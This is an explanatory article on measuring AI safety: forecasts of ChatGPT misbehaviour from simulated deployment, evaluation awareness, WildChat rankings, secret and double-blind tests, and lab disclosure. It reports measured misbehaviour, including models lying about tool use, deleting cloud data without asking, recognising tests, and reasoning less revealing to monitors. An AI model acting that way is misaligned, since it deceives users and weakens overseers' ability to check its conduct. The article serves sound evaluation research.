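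The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those. They used a judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and lying about tool use.

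Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that the third step would have caught GPT-5.1 sometimes using its web browser as a calculator and presenting the sums as searches. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the traffic they studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of whether the audit would catch something rarer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

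GPT-5.4 is the best test of the method, because the researchers registered their forecasts before they saw the outcomes. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and a revised version on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the real outcomes on 21 April. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The comparison set was the "challenging prompts" from OpenAI's system cards, real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. The rates might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one.

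Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of the 13 (54%). These cases span all three releases. Only four are from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four of them and the prompts in two.

Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the score couldn't change, and Williams and colleagues counted it as wrong each time. Harder prompts might have done better. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10.

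The simulation's advantage over the prompts also shrinks when small changes are included. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation gave the correct direction 20 times (74%) and the prompts 16 times (59%). For GPT-5.4 alone, each was correct in 7 of 9. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so 74% is a better guide than 92% to how reliable a predicted direction is.

Deployment Simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

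| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that the calculator habit would nearly disappear, but the habit became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate.

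To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its real replies. The model and the users were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation explained most of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect imitation of the live system, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

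On average, the simulation predicted no better than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66), and that assumption was closer in 9 of the 20 categories. But the assumption cannot predict a change, and the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The researchers made two corrections to these figures after seeing the outcomes. Both made their own method look worse, which is some reason to trust the corrections.

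The published data also show a safety score improving while real behaviour got worse. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate in the system cards on challenging prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%. But in real conversations, disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Deployment Simulation also got this change wrong, so replaying old conversations does not always prevent the same mistake.

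Rates measured in real use also drift over time. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next. Some of this drift may come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. If two labs publish rates from real use, the figures should cover the same weeks.

The method also can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. The method would probably miss a model that gave one user in ten million usable help with a weapon, so forecasts from ordinary conversations can't replace tests by skilled attackers.

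### Whether the model can tell

Real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2:

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Simulated ones | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model labels the conversation a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Its reasoning says its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
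| Its reasoning discusses graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76.0% |

The conventional tests included mathematics and coding benchmarks as well as tests of scheming. As in the 37-model study, whether a conversation was recognised as a test depended largely on its format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that were labelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

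The rates for simulated conversations are close enough to the real ones that a model's awareness of being tested probably distorts the forecasts very little, at least in ordinary chat. Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files, websites and other people's messages. Letting an unreleased model act on real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of this help and 49.5%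 of the time when it had all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but there are two other reasons for caution.

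First, the simulation was less convincing this time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement. Second, the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal incriminating information. Some of the fall in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

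### A version that outsiders can run

A fair comparison has to put both models in the same conversations, but labs can't share their users' private conversations. Publishing failure rates from each lab's own traffic would be misleading. Suppose two models both fail on 1% of risky requests, but such requests make up 0.1% of Lab A's traffic and 0.2% of Lab B's. Lab B would report twice as many failures per 100,000 messages, even though its model is equally safe.

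In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), both at OpenAI, tested whether public chats can substitute for a developer's own traffic data. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, for which researchers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misalignment in 19 categories with estimates from real ChatGPT traffic.

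The conversations were two to three years old, and people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. Even so, the typical error was around threefold or a little less. For the three newest models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Some errors were much larger, and covering 95% of the WildChat predictions requires a margin of a factor of about 11 in either direction.

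Errors of this size would be larger than many gaps between labs. Suppose Lab A scored 98% and Lab B 92% on a set of prompts, and one request in 1,000 resembles those prompts. Lab A's model would then give about 2 unsafe answers per 100,000 requests, and Lab B's about 8. If both estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, Lab B's true rate could be anything from less than half of Lab A's to 36 times as high.

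In practice the comparison should be better than that, because the same quirks of WildChat affect both models and partly cancel out. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two OpenAI models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but an outsider who found Lab A ahead in just one category would have only weak evidence that it was really ahead.

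Outsiders also can't see the models' full reasoning, which helps a judge tell whether a model knew it was misleading the user. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

WildChat was a much worse guide to the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, since six of the eight misalignment categories are agent-related, so they may have calculated the two figures differently. Larger errors in the agent categories aren't surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and about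 two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. Someone choosing a coding agent should give a WildChat ranking very little weight.

### Ranking models from four labs

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare labs, sending 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers, including OpenAI. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned, rather than apply OpenAI's list of categories, because developers disagree about what a model should refuse. They then ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged.

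Eleven of the models also had published scores from Anthropic's Petri. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This agreement is remarkable because the tests have little in common. In 3% of the WildChat sample, the user just said hello, whereas Petri uses invented scenarios meant to draw out serious misconduct.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results, and don't know which is right. The optimistic one is that WildChat picks up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, a cheap test on everyday chats would show a lot about how a model behaves under pressure. The other is that ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or giving in to users too easily, account for much of Petri's overall score. In that case the agreement shows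 that both tests measure general quality, and is little evidence about sabotage or deception.

Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for its most serious categories alone could separate these explanations. If the two no longer agreed, the second explanation would be the better one.

The age of the models may also explain some of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend over time in both sets of scores. If newer models generally do better on everything, any two reasonable tests will agree closely on a list that mixes old and new models. Buyers usually choose between models released within a few months of each other, and a correlation across 11 models of different ages doesn't show how well WildChat ranks models that close in age.

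Another problem is that an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models against their competitors. The judge didn't know which model had written each reply, but it may have preferred replies that followed rules like its own, because OpenAI's models share policies and safety training. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this possible bias.

Repeating the grading with another judge, o3, hardly changed the order of the 15 models (a correlation of 0.971, with 5 of 105 pairs reversed). The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring, because Anthropic built that tool and would have no reason to favour OpenAI. A rerun with judges from several labs would be better still, and outsiders could do it because WildChat is public.

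Nobody has checked WildChat forecasts against real traffic for any developer except OpenAI. Williams and colleagues point out that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models especially well because it came from older versions of ChatGPT. Other labs could test this by running the same comparison on their own private data and publishing the size of the errors.

### How often each kind of request comes up

A random sample of conversations automatically gives common requests more weight than rare ones. Most benchmarks don't, and this can hide a large difference between two models. Suppose a benchmark covers two categories of risky request and averages them equally:

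| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in category 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Failures in category 2 | 10% | 1% |
| Plain average | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Failures if category 1 makes up 90% of risky requests | 1.9% | 9.1% |

The last row shows each model's overall failure rate, which is the sum of its failure rate in each category multiplied by that category's share of requests. This is 1.9% for Model A (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%) and 9.1% for Model B (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 1%). Two models with identical scores would therefore have failure rates that differ almost fivefold in real use. If category 2 made up 90% of the requests instead, the two rates would swap. A tutoring company and a dating app could correctly choose different models based on the same two system cards.

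Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. They propose multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is, as estimated from WildChat. For example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 4.9% of its hate requests. Self-harm requests make up about 0.05% of WildChat and hate requests about 0.14%, so the expected failures are about 11 and 69 per million requests. The expected failure rate in use is therefore about six times higher for hate than for self-harm, compared with about twice as high on the benchmark.

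The method depends on accurate estimates of how common each category is. Claude 3 Haiku also failed to refuse 19.4% of requests about violence and extremism and 15.2% of those about sexual content. The review lists their shares of WildChat as 0.79% and 5.93%, but its results match only if those two figures are swapped. The listed shares imply about 9,000 failures per million requests for sexual content and 1,500 for violence, while the swapped shares imply about 1,200 and 11,500 respectively. The swap changes which category looks most urgent, even though the benchmark results stay the same.

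Frequency also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. In the example above, suppose category 1 is insults and category 2 is advice on poisoning someone, and a reader considers one failure in category 2 as bad as 100 in category 1. Model A then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 × 100, or 100.9, and Model B scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 × 100, or 19, so Model B is now much safer. Few benchmarks help readers choose these weights. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

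Weighting by use can also turn a comparison of models into a comparison of their popularity. In a demonstration, Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. But after assuming that ChatGPT had 59% of this use and Claude 3%, the researchers estimated that the total potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5.

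That total is useful to a health official deciding which company to talk to first. For a parent choosing between the two, potential harm per conversation is more useful. Dividing the published totals by the number of conversations gives a figure about 50% higher for Claude. These are rough estimates from a small demonstration, and the judge model's ratings exactly matched an expert's on only 77% of 30 sampled answers. Still, a comparison of two labs' models should weight each kind of request by how common it is and ignore how many customers each lab has.

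## Secret tests, outside testers and disclosure

No single party has everything the earlier checks require. Comparing two labs' models on new prompts requires prompts that neither lab has seen and access to both models. Testing both models with equal effort requires one team of attackers with the same access to each. Only the lab that trained a model knows which tests guided the training, and it rarely wants to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

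Somebody therefore has to take a risk, and the possible arrangements differ mainly in who takes it:

| Arrangement | Who can see the prompts | Who holds the model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | Everyone | The lab | The lab tunes to the prompts |
| Secret prompts sent to the lab's API | The tester, and the lab if it stores them | The lab | The prompts leak into training |
| The lab hands over its model | The tester | The lab and the tester | The weights leak |
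| Double-blind test | The tester | The lab, with a temporary copy in locked hardware | The lock has a flaw |
| Labs swap tests | Both labs | Each lab holds its own | Each test favours its author |

### Private questions and public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue for keeping a test's content secret, so that labs can't train on it, and publishing its design, so that outsiders can judge whether the test is any good. The content is the prompts, the answer key, the marking rule and the formula that turns marks into a score. The design is an account of what the test should measure, with evidence that it does.

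The SAT, an American college entrance exam, already works roughly like this. Its owner keeps the live questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The owner of a safety test could publish the same kinds of information, such as how well its scores predict failures in real use. Secrecy is harder to maintain in AI, though, because every prompt sent to a commercial model passes through its developer's computers, whereas a student forgets most of the questions.

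The argument for secrecy comes from economic models in which one party sets a test and another decides where to put its effort. If the prompts are public, tuning to them may be the easiest way for a lab to gain points. Keeping them secret and changing them between rounds prevents this and gives the lab more reason to improve the behaviour they sample.

Hiding how much each category counts towards a score can also help, but only under some conditions. Suppose a score averages cybersecurity and self-harm equally, and the same money would buy a lab 10 points on cybersecurity or 2 on self-harm. The lab will spend it all on cybersecurity and gain 5 points overall. Now suppose the tester announces that one of the two categories, chosen secretly at random, will count for 90% of the score. Spending everything on cybersecurity gains either 9 points or 1, while splitting the money equally gains 4.6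 or 1.4. Spending everything on cybersecurity still gains more on average (5 points against 3), so only a lab that dislikes risk will split the money. Truong and colleagues describe a published model in which secret category weights can likewise beat the best open scheme when the party being tested is risk-averse and knows its own strengths better than the tester does.

Other models give reasons against secrecy. In one, a hidden rule makes the test less accurate because the tester doesn't know what the people being tested believe about the rule. In another, people who pool their results can partly work out the hidden rule, which gives well-connected groups an advantage. A large lab might do the same by submitting many versions of an AI model and studying the scores. Truong and colleagues conclude that most of the models support secrecy as a way to curb gaming. But the models are analogies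 from employment contracts and automated decisions, and the paper has no experiment on whether the proposed split works for AI.

The main objection to private tests is that readers have to trust the owner. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and sells training data to AI developers. Its clients could gain an advantage without anyone cheating, because the same company's habits shape both their training data and the test. Honest mistakes are also harder to catch. Outsiders can question the AgentDojo attack rates in the comparison of agent benchmarks because the formula behind them is public, but they couldn't do that with a leaderboard that publishes only ranks.

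Secret prompts also don't stop a lab from choosing which results to publish. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published only the best result. If a lab did this on a safety test with 100 secret prompts, and all 27 versions had a true score of 92%, the best would score about 97% on average by luck alone. Readers therefore need to know how many versions the lab submitted.

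### AILuminate

AILuminate, a chatbot safety test from the industry nonprofit MLCommons, comes close to the split that Truong and colleagues recommend. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard in English. MLCommons planned equivalent tests in French, Hindi and Chinese. It bought new prompts from three suppliers and randomly drew two sets of 12,000 prompts from the same pool, one for practice and one for the official test. It publishes a tenth of the practice set, supplies the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential.

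Random drawing makes it easier to compare the published practice prompts with the unseen official ones, because neither set should be harder than the other for any model. The sets are also large enough to detect small differences. If a model gave unsafe answers to 2% of practice prompts and 3% of official ones, the 95% interval for the one-point difference would be about 0.6 to 1.4 points. MLCommons could calculate how far each lab's safety score drops from the practice set to the official set and compare the drops.

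Ghosh and colleagues do not publish a comparison of practice and official results. Their paper includes no scores, because MLCommons keeps them on its website and may update them.

Such a comparison would still miss some tuning. Suppliers could write several variants of one original prompt, so similar prompts may have ended up in both sets. A lab that trained on one set would then also score better on the other. The grader may also be more accurate on the practice set, because MLCommons trained parts of it on answers to practice prompts. Human grading of a sample from each set would show whether this matters.

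AILuminate reports grades as well as percentages. The grade depends on a ratio:

**relative ratio = model's share of unsafe answers / reference's share of unsafe answers**

To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", anything between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, whatever the reference. Here are the grades for two labs scoring 98% and 92%:

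| Reference's unsafe answers | Lab A (2% unsafe) | Lab B (8% unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Good | Poor |
| 4% | Very Good | Fair |
| 6% | Very Good | Good |

The labs are one grade apart in the last row and two apart in the others, although neither model has changed. As small open models improve, an unchanged commercial model can lose a grade. "Good" also covers a nearly threefold range of failure rates. The percentages are more useful than the grades for comparing two labs.

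MLCommons also keeps its judge models secret, because a lab that had them could use them to filter its own model's answers and get a perfect score even if the model wasn't perfectly safe. This secrecy conflicts with the advice to check who graded the answers and how, but the grader is at least the same for every model. Ghosh and colleagues say that they designed it to miss few unsafe answers, so it raises many false alarms, and that the resulting margin of error can span several grades.

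MLCommons' rules discourage training a model to refuse selectively on the tested topics. They also require the advertised product to have the same instructions and safeguards as the tested one. A lab that breaks the rules can be permanently banned, but MLCommons relies partly on the labs' own declarations to detect violations.

### The double-blind pilot

Sending a secret prompt to a lab's API risks exposing it. Labs often promise not to store such prompts, but readers cannot check that they keep the promise. In August 2026 Google and four partners announced a way to rely less on that promise. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which Google could not see the prompts and the testers could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

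The technical report is by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*. The method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In outline, it works like this:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
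2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside. Each party checks the fingerprint against the software it expects.
3. The lab sends in its weights and the tester sends in the prompts, both over encrypted connections.
4. Each party reviews the code that will run. Either can hide sensitive parts, as long as those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
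5. Once both approve, the model answers the prompts, the tester receives the results and the enclave shuts down.

The nonprofit OpenMined wrote the software that manages the approvals. AVERI, an institute that works on independent AI audits, ran the first test, using AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech, and AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the model's responses either. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

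Trask and colleagues give no safety scores, so their report is evidence that the method can work, not that Gemini is safe. They also describe some gaps in the protection. The testers could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint.

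This second gap matters because Google owned both the model and the cloud used in the pilot. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. A tester who distrusts Google would have more reason to trust the result if the enclave ran on another company's cloud and somebody else verified the fingerprint.

Even a perfect enclave prevents only leaks from the test into the lab's later training. That still helps in comparing labs, because a tester could use the same secret prompts on Lab A's model in March and on Lab B's in June without giving Lab B an advantage.

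The method does nothing about earlier exposure, for example if a supplier had already sold similar prompts to a lab. It also can't prevent a lab from tuning its model to the test's public design. A lab could write thousands of its own prompts for AILuminate's 12 hazards, much as Anthropic wrote near-copies of its blackmail test. Running a test inside an enclave also doesn't fix problems such as too few prompts or a poor grader.

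The tester also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, because a lab could upload a more cautious version. The tester could check by sending the same public prompts to both and comparing the answers.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing costs. The largest models would also need many linked machines, which the team has not tried yet.

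### When labs test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models did well at following the priority order of instructions but did worse than o3 on jailbreak tests. On OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

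Anthropic's finding about o3 is fairly convincing because it favours a competitor. Findings that favour the tester's own model are harder to interpret. A lab writes tests for the faults it worries about, which are also the ones it has worked hardest to fix. Its model can therefore have an advantage on those tests even if nobody tuned it to them.

Swapping tests makes it possible to estimate this advantage. Take Lab A's lead over Lab B on each lab's test, counting it as negative if Lab B is ahead:

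**home advantage = (A's lead on A's test − A's lead on B's test) / 2**

**lead without home advantage = (A's lead on A's test + A's lead on B's test) / 2**

In the earlier tests, GPT-5.2 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2 points on OpenAI's written rules and trailed it by 13 on Anthropic's. The average home advantage is therefore 7.5 points, and Claude leads by 5.5 points without it. If each rate comes from about 200 conversations, the 95% interval for the home advantage is roughly 4 to 11 points.

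A third company's model can show which developer has the larger advantage on its own test. Gemini 3 Pro did 6.3 points worse on Anthropic's test than on OpenAI's, which suggests that Anthropic's is about that much harder for an outsider. GPT-5.2 did 11.4 points worse, so its advantage on OpenAI's test is about 5 points. Claude did 3.6 points better on Anthropic's test despite the 6.3-point difference in difficulty, so its advantage there is about 10 points. These estimates are rough because there were so few conversations.

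The calculation assumes that a point means the same on both tests and that they measure similar behaviour. If Lab A's test is about cyberattacks and Lab B's is about flattery, each lab may win on its own test because its model really is better in that area. An average of the two results would then be useful to few customers.

### Testing the audit tool

If a tester keeps the scenarios secret, outsiders need some other evidence that the scores depend on the model. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks on the measuring tool and apply them to SimpleAudit, which they built for organisations such as Norwegian public agencies that have no suitable safety benchmark in their own language. Like Anthropic's Petri, SimpleAudit uses an auditor model and a judge model. It produces a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

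**The tool should give different scores to models that are known to differ.** The researchers compared ordinary Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with versions altered to remove their refusals. They used eight Norwegian scenarios and ran each combination of models ten times. With the two largest local models as auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of the altered one 89% to 100% of the time.

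**Most of the variation should come from the model under test.** The researchers changed the tested model, the auditor and the judge independently. They then calculated partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors' effects. (These shares can add up to more than 1.)

| Auditors and judges used | Tested model | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local models only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
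| Local models and GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The tested model matters most, but in the second row the auditor matters almost as much. Gautam and colleagues found that when the same judge grades both models, its general strictness partly cancels out, whereas a different auditor can change how the models compare. Two labs' audit scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same auditor model questioned both labs' models.

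**The score should change little when the test is rerun.** For ordinary models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by a mean of 8.3 points, and a nine-run average differed by 0.9. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs make a score stable to within about one point.

That conclusion looks too optimistic, because the ten-run average includes the same nine runs, so the two can hardly differ. If the scatter is roughly normal, a typical deviation of 8.3 points for one run implies a standard deviation of about 11. A fresh set of ten runs would then have a margin of error of about 7 points, and the difference between two models would have a margin of about 10 points. Reducing that margin to six points, the gap between Lab A and Lab B, would take about 26 runs of each model.

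The first check is also easy to pass, because a model with its refusals removed behaves far more differently from the original than two well-trained commercial models do from each other. A tester who wants to measure a six-point gap should show that the tool can detect a known difference of about that size.

The choice of judge matters most for severe failures. Of the cases GPT-5 graded as serious, the smallest judge passed 44% or rated them as minor. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded the cases again. When Gautam and colleagues compared two real candidates for public-sector use, Borealis and Gemma 3, the safer choice depended on the kind of scenario and on whether they looked at average scores or critical failures.

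Passing all three checks doesn't show that a tool measures safety in real use. Gautam and colleagues leave that question to the organisation that will deploy the model.

### What outside testers can see

Outside testers can only do as much as the lab's terms allow. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, collected those terms for eight companies, partly from the companies' own survey answers:

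| Company | Most open access for testers | Longest continuous access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of the model | Not stated | After company review |
| OpenAI | No filters, no refusal training | 2 to 3 weeks | Freely for tests of the released model, otherwise after review |
| Google DeepMind | No filters | 3 to 5 weeks | Not stated |
| xAI | No filters, no refusal training | Over 5 weeks | After company review |
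| Z.ai | No filters, no refusal training | Not stated | Freely after release |

The institute found nothing to report for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Differences in testers' access can affect the scores. In a test of dangerous abilities, the testers of Google's model had to work around its trained refusals, while those testing OpenAI's model could use a version without them. OpenAI's model could therefore look more dangerous just because the company gave testers better access.

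The right to publish affects which results readers see. If a company can review and redact reports, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set. OpenAI had the final say on which findings went into its system cards, although the testing group METR published its full report on GPT-5. Google DeepMind's own staff wrote up its testers' results, and the company did not name the testers, so readers can't ask them what it left out.

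All five companies offered some protection against storing testers' prompts, but OpenAI did so only on request and where technically feasible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by committing companies that sign it not to store or analyse outside testers' prompts and results without permission. They also promise adequate access, and the code lists a model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards as examples. None of the five companies' entries mentions access to internal activity, which testers could use to look for a model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

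### What a lab should disclose

Much of this information costs a lab little to publish, since it already has it. A common format would also help, and IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes an international effort to make results easier to compare and reuse. For each safety score, a lab should disclose:

1. **The exact test.** This means the version and format of the prompts, the harness, the judge model and its instructions, and the sampling settings. Readers can then check whether two scores come from the same test.
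2. **The number of prompts, with results for each prompt or category.** Readers can use these to calculate margins of error and give each kind of request the weight it has in their own use.
3. **Every test that guided the training, including near-copies, and the number of model versions tried.** This shows which scores need support from a held-out audit and which may be the luckiest of many.
4. **Terms for outside tests on secret prompts, including whether the lab stores them.** Outsiders need such access to compare the labs' drops from published to unseen prompts.
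5. **The budget for attacks, the attackers' skill and the searches that found nothing.** Without these, a low attack success rate may only reflect a weak attack.
6. **Scores with and without safeguards, and the rate of over-refusal.** Readers can then separate what a model can do from what it will do, and safety from strictness.
7. **How often the model voiced awareness of being tested, and whether the lab trained it not to.** This helps a reader decide whether a more realistic version of the test is necessary.
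8. **Forecasts of misbehaviour in use, with the rates observed after release.** These show whether better scores came with better behaviour.
9. **Who tested the model, with what access, and who could edit the findings.** A reader can then judge how much weight to give the absence of bad news.
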